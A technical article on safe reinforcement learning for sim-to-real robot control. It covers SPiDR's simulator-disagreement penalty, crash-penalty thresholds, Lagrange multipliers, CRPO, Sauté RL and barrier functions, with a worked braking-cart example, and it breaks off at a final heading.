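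The formula for the charge in As and colleagues' paper has one more factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the proof needs. The extra factor is conservative, but it would rule out both actions in this example. It matters little in practice because SPiDR replaces all these constants with one adjustable weight.

The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget. If none can, As and colleagues see only two remedies: a better simulator and careful learning on the real system.

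### Measuring disagreement in place of the unknown error

Nobody can compute W without knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR substitutes a quantity that the simulators can supply. Given a state and an action, n simulators with different physical parameters each predict the next state, and the program adds up the variances of the predictions:

u(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is component j of the next state in simulator i. The penalised cost becomes c + λu. (This λ is a fixed weight, unlike the multiplier that a CMDP algorithm adjusts as it trains.) The full procedure is:

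1. The engineer supplies λ, a starting policy and the distribution of physical parameters.
2. The program draws N simulators in which the policy will run and, for each one, n more simulators for comparison.
3. In each of the N simulators, in parallel, the policy picks an action a in the current state s.
4. That simulator computes the next state, the reward r and the cost c.
5. The n comparison simulators each compute a next state from the same s and a.
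6. The program calculates u(s, a) from those n states and adds λu to the cost.
7. It stores the state, action, reward and penalised cost, discards the comparison states, and continues the run from the next state found in step 4.
8. A CMDP algorithm uses the stored runs to find the policy with the highest average reward whose average penalised cost is within d.

The comparison simulators and the added penalty are the only changes to ordinary domain randomization. The comparison simulators restart from the policy's current state at every step, so u measures disagreement over that step alone. It also includes any randomness within the simulators. In the three-state example, all the simulators are identical, but u is still about 0.25 for both actions because their randomly drawn next states differ.

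With only one simulator (n = 1), there is no disagreement to penalize, so the method reduces to domain randomization. On three simulated walking and running robots, As and colleagues tried ensemble sizes from 1 to 128. With eight or more simulators, the policies stayed within budget on all three robots, and using up to 32 added little training time.

The charge applies only during training, so it can use information that the finished policy will lack. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, while the program calculated u from exact simulated positions and speeds. The policy met its budget under changed dynamics, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30.

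### The charge for braking

Suppose three comparison simulators have full braking strengths of 4, 5 and 6 m/s², and the cart brakes fully from 4 m/s for one 0.1-second step. The simulators predict speeds of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 m/s, which have a variance of 0.0067. Their predicted positions differ by at most a centimetre, which adds less than 1% to u.

| Braking command | Predicted speeds after 0.1 s (m/s) | u per step | Steps to stop, nominal brakes | Total u | Stopping distance, nominal brakes |
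|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 | 0.0067 | 8 | 0.053 | 1.6 m |
| Half | 3.8, 3.75, 3.7 | 0.0017 | 16 | 0.027 | 3.2 m |
| Quarter | 3.9, 3.875, 3.85 | 0.0004 | 32 | 0.013 | 6.4 m |

Braking half as hard incurs a quarter of the charge per step but takes twice as many steps, so the total charge halves. The charge therefore favours gentle braking, which requires the cart to start braking early.

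The charge doesn't depend on the wall, so full braking from 2.0 m incurs the same charge as full braking from 1.6 m, and only the ordinary cost of a crash distinguishes them. The charge makes the cart safer by leaving it some braking force in reserve. A cart that starts to brake 3.2 m from the wall must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² on average, which is 63% of what the weakest brakes can deliver. If the real brakes also have a delay of 0.1 seconds, the figure rises to 71%. A policy that responds to its gap and speed can brake harder to compensate, even though none of the simulators included a delay.

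### Where the guarantee stops

The safety theorem holds for a charge that really is at least as large as the simulators' error. SPiDR's charge is λu, so the guarantee now depends on whether λu is large enough. In an appendix, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α,

worst W(s, a) ≤ C₁u(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where C₁ to C₄ are constants, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of n. This result needs several assumptions, and the cart violates some of them.

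L has to be finite, which means that a small change in the state can only cause a small change in expected future cost. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the cart has the weakest brakes. If it brakes fully from 2.000 m, it stops in time, but from 1.999 m it crashes. One millimetre changes the cost from 0 to 1, and moving the two starting points closer together doesn't shrink the jump, so no finite L exists. Random variation in the brakes would smooth the jump, as would a cost that depends on the severity of the crash. As and colleagues based their race car's cost on its kinetic energy when it hits an obstacle.

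The sim-to-real gap must be mild. ε limits how far the real dynamics, and those of each simulator, can differ from the average over all the simulators. As and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if an outcome can occur in reality but has zero probability under the average. For a cart without noise, it is infinite even if the true brake strength is inside the simulated range, because the real cart reaches one exact speed and a continuous range gives any exact speed zero probability. As and colleagues argue that most real systems have some noise.

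The predictions must also differ by some minimum amount at every state and action, because W is a distance while u is a squared distance, which shrinks faster as the predictions get closer. If the real cart has the weakest brakes, the worst simulator is wrong by 0.2 m/s after a step of full braking, which is 30 times u. The error is 60 times u at half braking and 120 times u at quarter braking, so any finite λ is too small if the braking is gentle enough. The cart does not meet the condition, because all the simulators predict 4 m/s when it coasts, which makes u zero.

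The terms containing n correct for using a limited number of comparison simulators, and the proof assumes a finite number of states. With 100 states, eight simulators and α = 0.05, one of these terms is ten times the greatest possible distance between two states, so the inequality holds for any real system and gives no assurance. Reducing that term to the greatest possible distance would take about 3,700 simulators. Only experiments support the finding that eight simulators are enough.

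Adding more simulators does not remove the term C₂ε, which represents the error that all the simulators share. The algorithm does not penalize this error. For example, suppose the floor slopes down towards the wall at 1 in 50, but every simulator has a level floor. A real cart that coasts at 4.00 m/s for 0.1 seconds will speed up to 4.02 m/s. The simulators all predict 4.00 m/s, so u is zero and the policy receives no penalty, whatever the value of λ.

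*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) measured this kind of failure in models learned from data. Three neural networks predicted how a T-shaped block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. The networks had trained on a single friction setting and made little use of the block's previous motion, so changing the friction did not make their predictions diverge.

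Khan and Šiljak's networks differed only in their random starting weights and their samples of the same data. SPiDR's simulators differ in their physical parameters by design, so if friction is one of them, the simulators will disagree about how far a block slides. But the failure carries over to anything all the simulators share, such as a level floor or instant brakes. Some of the other measurements are more favourable to SPiDR, which uses only one-step disagreement. On the normal floor, disagreement was a fair guide to which one-step predictions were poor, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation fell to 0.22 when the networks predicted 15 steps ahead from their own output.

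In their conference slides, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic", which describes λu fairly. The theorem explains why a penalty of this form can make transfer safe, but an engineer can't verify the theorem's conditions without knowing the real system.

### Simulated tests with errors that the ensemble lacks

Experiments can test whether the heuristic still works when the simulators share an error. As and colleagues trained policies for six tasks in one set of simulators and tested them in another. For most tasks, the test changed something that was the same in every training simulator. For a four-legged runner, for example, the training simulators had different motor strengths but the same friction and body density, and the test varied friction and density. For a race car, the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and the test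 simulator included them.

SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single nominal simulator both exceeded it every time. RAMU, the risk-averse method, earned similar rewards to SPiDR on the four walking, running and balancing tasks, but on the race car only SPiDR met the budget.

The cart example suggests why a penalty for one kind of uncertainty can protect against another. Simulators with different motor strengths disagree most about forceful actions, which often also magnify errors in mass, friction or delay. As and colleagues mapped u for the pole on a cart and found that it generally increased with the size of the action. For any action other than zero, u was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push decides which way the pole falls. This overlap between known and unknown uncertainties is common in mechanical systems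 but not guaranteed, since the sloping floor affects the cart even when the action is zero.

They also checked whether the charge was large enough. On all six tasks, the average of λu was larger than the difference between test and training cost, although the two were nearly equal for a walking humanoid. This check covers the average over a run, which is what an expected cost budget requires, but it could miss a brief period near the limit when the charge was too small.

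Wider randomization did not achieve the same result. When As and colleagues widened the range of the race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, domain randomization still exceeded the budget at every width, because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces.

Tests by other researchers are less uniform. Han and Feng compared SPiDR with their own method, which adapts to the new system after deployment. They used two simulated tasks, each with 64 unfamiliar test environments.

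| Task and cost limit | Method | Cost in test | Reward in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among hazards, limit 10 | Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| | SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| | Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| Driving behind another car, limit 20 | Domain randomization | 21.6 | 405 |
| | SPiDR | 18.5 | 280 |
| | Han and Feng's method | 16.8 | 365 |

In Han and Feng's tests, SPiDR removed most of the excess cost on the navigation task but still ended slightly over the limit, on a benchmark where As and colleagues had found it safe. The two groups used different training algorithms and different changes in dynamics, so both results can be right, but they show that adding the disagreement penalty does not guarantee staying within the limit. Han and Feng also saw SPiDR's agent sometimes stop moving to avoid cost, which is a natural response if every movement is penalized.

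*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) reports a better safety result for SPiDR, which stayed within the limit on three simulated transfer tasks, each with 20 training runs. SPiDR earned less reward than the paper's own method, Dejavu, which had up to ten million steps of data from the target system, while SPiDR had none.

### Choosing λ

The right λ depends on the units of the state, because u adds the variances of quantities measured in metres, radians and metres per second. Recording the cart's speed in centimetres per second would multiply that speed's contribution to u by 10,000. An engineer should therefore put the components on comparable scales before choosing λ, and can't copy a value from another machine.

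As and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. Record u during simulated training to find its order of magnitude.
2. Choose a range of values for which λu is about 1, so that the charge is similar in size to the cost of a violation. (The paper prints this condition as 1/u ≈ 1, which appears to be a misprint.)
3. Start with the largest value on the real system, and lower it until the measured cost closely matches the budget.

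In simulation, λ did not need very precise tuning. As and colleagues tested nine values from 0 to 0.95 on a pole-balancing task with several ranges of motor strength. With λ = 0.6, the policy met its budget for every range but earned somewhat less reward. The real race car needed a much larger λ, and 45, the smallest nonzero value they tried, was enough.

The second step suits costs that can recur on many steps, such as the cost of a joint being outside its soft limit. It works badly for the cart, which can crash only once. If u is 0.0067, the rule gives λ = 150. A stop with full braking then has a total cost of 8, while driving into the wall without braking has a cost of 1, so a training algorithm that tries to reduce the cost may learn to crash. To stop within a budget of 0.25, the cart would have to brake at about 3% of full force over 51 m. When a violation can happen only once, the engineer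 should compare its cost with the total charge for a whole run. With a λ of about 9, the cart can brake at up to roughly half force within the same budget, and a crash still has a much higher cost than a stop.

Every policy is zero-shot by the usual definition, because none trains on the real machine. The first policy to run there, with the largest λ, is a true test of safety on first contact. It will be safe if the engineer's initial λ is large enough, and As and colleagues say that choosing such a λ requires prior knowledge, for example of how accurate the simulator is. The final policy is not such a test, because in the third step the engineer selects it using measurements from the real machine, which partly explains its low cost there.

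Matching the measured cost to the budget also requires incurring some cost. This is acceptable when the cost counts steps inside a safety margin, as it did for the Go1's joints. For the cart and the wall, the policy could match a budget of 0.25 crashes per run only by crashing. An engineer with a limit on crashes should keep the first λ that works, or define the cost by a margin in front of the wall and tune λ against that cost. The engineer could also use the cautious policy as a starting point for careful learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this in its simulated transfer experiments, starting from safe policies trained with SPiDR.

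### Why a tighter budget is not enough

A simpler way to be pessimistic is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. This amounts to adding the same charge at every step, whatever the policy does, so it does not steer the cart toward gentle braking.

The budget also can't be tightened below zero. In the earlier example with simulated brakes between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² and real ones of 4 m/s², the policy that starts full braking at 1.78 m already has a simulated cost of zero, so no tighter budget would rule it out. A charge for disagreement can still limit the cart to half braking, but the range is half as wide, so u is a quarter as large and λ has to be four times as large. At half force, the cart with the weakest simulated brakes has to start braking at 3.56 m. From there, the real cart can stop with 56% of its braking force.

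As and colleagues also object that CMDP algorithms often train poorly with a budget of zero, and that a uniform charge large enough for the most uncertain states is needlessly large everywhere else. On their real race car, the cost exceeded the limit even when the budget in simulation was zero.

A uniform charge can give some protection against errors that all the simulators share, which a charge for disagreement cannot. The leftover term C₂ε is the same in every state, so a smaller budget could cover it. The engineer would have to guess ε, but a modest reduction in the budget, in addition to λu, would help.

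### An earlier method that adapts the charge

Adding model uncertainty to the cost predates SPiDR. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) used it in a method called CAP, which learns its model from the system it controls. CAP repeatedly fits a model to the data so far, finds a policy whose cost stays within the budget after the uncertainty penalty is added, runs that policy on the system, and stores the new data.

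The bound behind CAP has the same form as SPiDR's, but the data make it possible to prove that the charge is large enough. For a system with finitely many states and actions, the charge at each state-action pair is proportional to

√( (S/8n) × ln(4SA/δ) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the system has tried that action in that state. With probability at least 1 − δ, any policy that meets the penalised budget is safe on the real system. A slightly larger charge extends the guarantee to every policy that runs during training. The charge shrinks as data accumulate, whereas SPiDR's simulators disagree just as much after a year of safe operation as on the first day.

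The price is extreme caution. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the expression equals 8.9/√n, so the system has to try every action in every state about 7,900 times to bring it down to 0.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that with such a charge there may be no acceptable policy. In practice they use κ/√n, or the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks multiplied by κ, and adjust κ after each run:

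new κ = old κ + step size × (measured cost − cost limit),

with κ never falling below zero. If a run costs more than the limit, the next policy is more cautious, and if it costs less, the next policy is less so. SPiDR's third tuning step is a manual version of this rule that only ever goes down.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP had no violations during training and came close to the best possible reward, while every fixed κ that Ma and colleagues tried led to some violations. On a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 out of 100 training runs. A standard model-free method took ten times as many steps to reach a similar reward, with 108 violating runs.

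CAP did worse on a car-racing game with camera images and a cost limit of zero, where any skid was a violation. It skidded in about 93 of 200 runs, compared with 172 for a competing method. The measured cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so κ can only rise, and it rises only after a skid. Adjusting κ this way is useful in simulation or for a soft limit, but it can't prevent a machine's first collision.

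## Setting the size of the penalty for a violation

A pessimistic simulator makes the cart hit the wall in training, but the policy learns to avoid the wall only if the penalty for a crash exceeds the reward gained by risking one. Suppose the cart loses one point of reward for each metre between the wall and the point where it starts braking, and P points for a crash. With the weakest brakes, the cart must brake from 2.0 m to stop in time, which loses two points. The best policy is therefore to drive into the wall without braking if P is 1.9, but to brake from 2.0 m if P is 2.1. Raising P further, even to 1,000, doesn't change the best policy.

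### How large is large enough

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that suffices for any system with deterministic dynamics. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step, and an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. The agent then receives a penalty of C on the step of the violation and on every later step.

A policy that enters a doomed state can collect at most r_max for H steps before it starts to pay C. Its total is at most

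[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

A policy that stays safe forever collects at least r_min on every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. The best doomed run scores less than the worst safe run if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 50, the penalty C must exceed about 0.65 if γ = 0.99, and about 193 if γ = 0.9. The discount factor matters this much because the reward for a risky action comes immediately, while the penalty can come up to 50 steps later. Discounting over 50 steps reduces the penalty to 61% of its original size at γ = 0.99 and to 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

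C is a penalty per step, but most training programs end a run at the first violation. The program must then apply the whole discounted sum, C/(1 − γ), at once. With C = 0.65 and γ = 0.99, that sum is 65, so a one-off penalty of 0.65 would be 100 times too small.

| Discount factor | Steps to failure, H | C per step | One-off penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
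| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, H is 10 for the cart at 4 m/s, because even the weakest brakes would have stopped it within a second. At 8 m/s, H is 20.

The penalty given by the formula also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Many engineers deduct a point per step until the task is done, so rewards run from −1 to 0. For γ = 0.99 and H = 50, the one-off penalty then rises from 65 to 165, because a slow but safe run can lose as much as 100 points and a crash must be worse. If a crash ends the run with no penalty, the policy may learn to crash because doing so stops the deductions.

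The derivation assumes a correct model. When the model is uncertain, Thomas and colleagues have it predict a set of possible next states, and they plan for the worst one. If the set always contains the true next state, the resulting value is never too optimistic, and the policy's choice is safe wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). In their experiments, however, they averaged over multiple models because planning for the worst one was too conservative and hampered exploration.

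### Why a larger penalty doesn't change the best policy

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. They assume deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on the time between entering a doomed state and failing, and show that there is then a finite threshold p* for the penalty. With any one-off penalty above p*, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because a safe policy doesn't incur it.

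In the formula, p* grows exponentially with the ratio of the longest time to failure to the policy's time horizon τ. A reward t seconds ahead has weight e^(−t/τ), so a small τ has the same effect as a low γ. In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains one point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. The formula gives a threshold of 59 for a horizon of 0.2 seconds and 4.2 for a horizon of 1.5 seconds. For 100 seconds the threshold rises to 5.9, because a robot with a long horizon gives more weight to the points it will lose on the shelf. Raising γ therefore lowers the threshold only up to a point if safe behaviour has negative rewards.

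The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In a second example, a satellite must stay at a certain height without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If it gets one point for resting at that height and zero elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If it also gets the point for passing near that height at any speed, the necessary penalty is 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover can still collect reward on its way past. A reward that instead deducts points for high speed and thrust needs a penalty of 136. It is often easier to remove rewards that a system can collect when it can no longer recover than to find a penalty that outweighs them. For example, a cart rewarded for speed gets the most points when it can no longer stop.

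Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earliest event in a chain that leads to failure, since this shortens the delay. Penalties that rise before the limit is reached, which the next section covers, also shorten it.

The theorem applies to exactly optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for policies that are only approximately optimal. A neural network that estimates long-run reward uses the same parameters for safe and doomed states, so a huge penalty on one side of the boundary can distort its estimates on the other.

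### What an oversized penalty does to training

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found that penalties slow learning when they are too large. They first tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a goal and a lava square, where a random action replaced the chosen one 25% of the time. Small penalties produced policies that fell into the lava, and large ones slowed convergence.

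This doesn't contradict Massiani and colleagues, whose theorem is about which policy is best, not how long a program takes to find it. A large, rare penalty makes scores noisy. If 1% of runs crash and the penalty is 10 points, it adds a standard deviation of about one point to a run's score. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the standard deviation is about 100, and the program needs roughly 10,000 runs to measure the average score to within a point. A policy that still acts partly at random will also sometimes crash when it gets close to the limit, so with a huge penalty it may learn to keep away from the limit before it has learned to stop.

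Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore look for the smallest penalty that guarantees safety, which they call the minmax penalty. They study tasks without discounting, in which every run ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. The reward on entering an unsafe state should then be just below

min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D/K }.

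D, the "diameter", is the longest expected length of a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. K, the "controllability", measures the smallest difference that changing the policy makes to the probability of ending safely. K is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. With rewards between −1 and 0 and runs of at most 50 steps, the penalty is 50 if K = 1 and 250 if K = 0.2.

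The formula is better read as a safe upper estimate of the penalty needed. The paper presents the value as exact, so that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but this can't be true in general because D is based on the slowest policy that finishes. In a ten-by-ten grid with one lava square, a policy can wind through nearly all 100 squares, which makes D almost 100. But if the goal is within 20 steps of every square, a penalty of 30 is enough.

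Since D and K are hard to measure, the practical algorithm sets K to 1 and replaces the rest with running estimates. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the learner has assigned to any state so far. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, the algorithm failed far less often than two constrained methods with a budget of zero, but it earned less reward and took long detours around obstacles. The method applies only to violations that end the run.

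### When transitions are random

With random transitions, the threshold may not exist. In the cart example, a penalty of just over two points is still enough if brake strength varies evenly between 4 and 6 m/s² from run to run. But suppose weak brakes are rare, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at 4 m/s² to its peak at 6 m/s². Braking one centimetre later than 2.0 m then saves 0.01 points and adds a 0.01% risk of a crash. With a penalty of 10 points, the expected penalty from this risk is only 0.001 points, so the best policy brakes later than 2.0 m and crashes in about 0.23% of runs. A penalty of 100 points reduces the crash rate to about 0.0025%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, even though a perfectly safe policy exists.

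If the brakes fail completely in one run out of 1,000, no policy that approaches the wall is perfectly safe, and a larger penalty can now do harm. If a run earns 8 points and a parked cart earns none, the best policy under any penalty above about 8,000 is to stay parked. Massiani and colleagues expect this sort of lost performance wherever no policy can rule out failure, and recommend a limit on the risk instead.

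Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their formula for random dynamics, without experiments. It separates actions that can keep the chance of a violation below p from all others, which must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The stricter of their two conditions in the examples below is

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p).

The formula makes sense only if qγ^H is larger than p, but the paper's definitions force q to be at most p. It becomes useful if there is a clear gap between the two kinds of action. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 50 and p = 1%, C has to exceed 2.4 if the other actions fail at least half the time, and 19 if they fail at least 10% of the time. No penalty can reliably separate a risk of 4.9% from one of 5.1%, because a small difference in reward would outweigh the difference in risk.

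A fixed penalty is also a poor way to meet a budget above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action, one risky action and a budget that allows the risky one 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the score doesn't steer training towards the mixture that the budget allows.

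### Letting the training program adjust the penalty

The most common alternative is the Lagrange multiplier, or primal-dual, method. The policy trains on r − λc, and after each batch of runs the program updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d)),

where α is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which one network predicts future reward and another predicts future cost. The engineer chooses a budget instead of a penalty, but also has to choose α and the starting value of λ.

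These choices can matter a great deal. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy decides how long a simulated machine can go without a new control command. One baseline used a multiplier with d = 0.01 and α = 0.01. Even if the measured cost were 1, λ would rise by only 0.0099 per update, so it would take about 100 updates to reach 1. On a pendulum, the best saved version of the policy had a violation rate of 8%, but the final version averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between training runs. On a quadrotor, the rate rose from 35% to 59%.

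Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, do without a multiplier. Before each update, their program estimates the policy's cost and compares it with the budget plus a tolerance η:

- if cost ≤ d + η, it takes one step to increase the reward;
- if cost > d + η, it takes one step to reduce the cost.

CRPO returns a policy chosen at random from those that passed the first test. It switches immediately, whereas a multiplier that has grown large keeps penalising the policy for some time after the cost is back within budget. Xu and colleagues prove that the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, and they cite a slower rate of 1/T^(1/4) for an earlier primal-dual method in problems with too many states to list. Ignoring constants, cutting the excess to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates at the first rate and 10,000 times as many at the second. In two simulated balancing and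 swinging tasks, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at their limits, while the primal-dual method overshot and undershot them.

The tolerance η needs to be set carefully when the cost is a crash. Xu and colleagues used η = 0.5, which suited their tasks. For the cart, that value would allow a crash in half of all runs, in addition to the crashes the budget already allows.

Both methods control average cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead give each run its own budget and add the unspent part, z, to the state. It starts at z = d, and after each step

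new z = (z − c)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. While z is at least zero, the policy receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives −n on every step, whatever it does. Because z is part of the state, the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out.

On a simulated double pendulum, the primal-dual method and another constrained method met the budget on average, but exceeded it from some starting positions and stayed under it from others. Sauté RL kept to the budget more consistently. It also requires choosing a penalty size, n, and the results resemble those of *ROSARL*. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, since the normal rewards in that task had a magnitude of at most one.

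### Why a zero budget is hard

An engineer who wants no crashes would naturally set d = 0. A multiplier can then only rise, like the weight κ in CAP. As Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO*, the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it starts low, the policy may remain unsafe, and if it starts high, it cannot come down when the policy becomes too cautious.

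The theory behind multipliers also breaks down. It usually relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the budget with room to spare. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), the condition gives a finite bound on the best multiplier. If a policy's cost is below the budget by a margin m, the bound is

λ ≤ (best reward within the budget − that policy's reward)/m.

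With a reward difference of 10, the bound is 100 for a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.01. With a budget of zero, no policy can have a margin, so the bound no longer applies. Recent theory still assumes a margin. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does so in analysing a multiplier that starts at zero, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for an algorithm whose final policy doesn't violate its expected-cost limits. A finite penalty may still work without the bound. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues covers the case of zero risk, but it assumes deterministic dynamics, and the cart with rare weak brakes shows that this assumption matters.

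Methods that switch between increasing reward and reducing cost can instead neglect the reward. With d = 0 and a very small η, one crash in a batch makes CRPO ignore the reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the best nearby policy within the budget, and if it finds none, it also works only on reducing cost. Wagner and colleagues construct an example in which the reward lies beyond a state with one unsafe action. The policy could learn to avoid that action, but the quickest way to reduce cost is to avoid the state. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering the state above its starting value, so the policy collects less reward than the best safe policy.

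They compared 11 methods on standard simulated tasks, with a cost limit of zero for all the existing ones. In one task, a simple robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards:

| Method | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.11 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |

PPO and TRPO are two standard training algorithms. SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method, requires each update to achieve a fixed share, here 75%, of the greatest cost reduction available, and otherwise increases reward. It balanced reward and safety better than the other methods, but nearly a third of its runs still had a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when using the policy on a real system. Raising the limit to 15 for the existing methods made them less safe and added little reward on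 the easier tasks.

Sauté RL handles a zero budget more simply. The first violation makes z negative, and the policy incurs a penalty of n on every step from then on. Thomas and colleagues derive C for the same arrangement, so their formula gives a suitable n when the dynamics are deterministic. But the published code divides the cost by the budget d, so an engineer would have to remove that step first.

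A zero budget doesn't suit SPiDR, because its penalty for disagreement gives almost every action a positive cost. As and colleagues define their problem with the budget d above zero. For a hard limit such as the wall, a fixed penalty from the formula is a reasonable starting point. A multiplier is better for a cost that the policy may incur occasionally, such as time inside a safety margin.

### Signs of a penalty that is too low or too high

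If the penalty is too low, the policy keeps violating the limit in simulation after its reward has levelled off. Its runs may also be short, because it collects reward quickly and then crashes. The methods that Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared with their own showed this pattern, with high rewards, short runs and frequent collisions. If the penalty is set by a multiplier λ, a similar warning sign is that λ is still rising when training ends.

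If the penalty is too high, the policy commits few violations but hardly attempts the task. The cart stays parked, or stops many metres from the wall even with the weakest brakes. Learning is slow, and training runs with different random seeds may produce very different policies. Thomas and colleagues observed a milder effect in simulation, where a larger C led to fewer violations during training but slower gains in reward.

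The engineer can check whether the penalty is large enough by training again with half the penalty and with twice the penalty. If all three penalties are above the threshold, the policies should behave almost identically, and the smallest penalty that prevents violations is usually the easiest to train with. If doubling the penalty reduces violations, the original was too low. If even a tenfold increase doesn't reduce them, the penalty is probably not the cause. Some runs may start in states from which a violation is unavoidable, or the policy's inputs may lack a measurement needed to predict violations.

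## Shaping the penalty near the limit with a barrier function

A flat penalty treats a cart that stops 1 cm short of the wall exactly like one that stops 50 cm short. A barrier penalty separates the two. If x is the gap in metres, a logarithmic barrier could be

penalty = −0.1 × ln(x),

which is 0 at 1 m, 0.23 at 10 cm and 0.46 at 1 cm. The training program can then learn from near misses as well as from crashes. Beyond 1 m the formula turns negative and would pay the cart for staying away, so the program should set the penalty to zero there.

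The logarithmic barrier penalty goes to infinity as the cart approaches the wall, but very slowly. With the weakest brakes, the cart needs a crash penalty of just over two points, and the barrier reaches two points only when the cart is two nanometres from the wall. A logarithmic barrier can therefore supplement a flat penalty but not replace it.

### The weight μ sets a margin

Barrier penalties come from interior-point optimisation. A hard limit is equivalent to a penalty that is zero inside the permitted region and infinite outside it. Gradient-based search can't use this penalty directly, but the logarithmic barrier is a smooth approximation of it, as *CLARA* (2021) explains. An interior-point solver starts inside the region, minimises the objective plus μ times the barrier, reduces the weight μ, and repeats. The solutions approach the limit from inside.

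Suppose again that the cart loses one point for each metre between the wall and the point where it starts braking, and that the program charges the barrier once, where the cart stops. With nominal brakes, a cart that stops at a gap of g loses

1.6 + g − μ ln(g),

which is smallest at g = μ. With μ = 0.1 the cart stops 10 cm short, and with μ = 0.01 it stops 1 cm short. In optimisation this gap is an error, which the solver removes by shrinking μ. In a simulator that may be wrong, it is a safety margin. Ten centimetres is enough for real brakes of 4.7 m/s² or more, and the weakest brakes need μ = 0.4. Like any fixed margin, it is right at only one speed.

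The inverse barrier, μ/x, is much flatter far from the limit and much steeper close to it. With μ = 0.01, it gives the same 10 cm margin. The table compares both with two modified logarithmic barriers, explained below, that stay finite past the limit.

| Gap to the wall | Logarithmic, −0.1 ln(x) | Inverse, 0.01/x | Relaxed logarithmic | Smoothed logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
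| 10 cm | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 cm | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 10 cm past the wall | undefined | −0.10 | 0.63 | 1.56 |

The penalty in the last row is −0.10 because x is negative once the cart has passed through the wall. A program that still evaluates 0.01/x at that point rewards the cart for crashing.

In *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021) recentre the barrier for quantities with limits on both sides, such as a joint angle, so that the barrier's value and slope are zero at a chosen point between the limits. They describe μ as a trade-off between optimal performance and safety during learning.

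### When the cart jumps over the barrier

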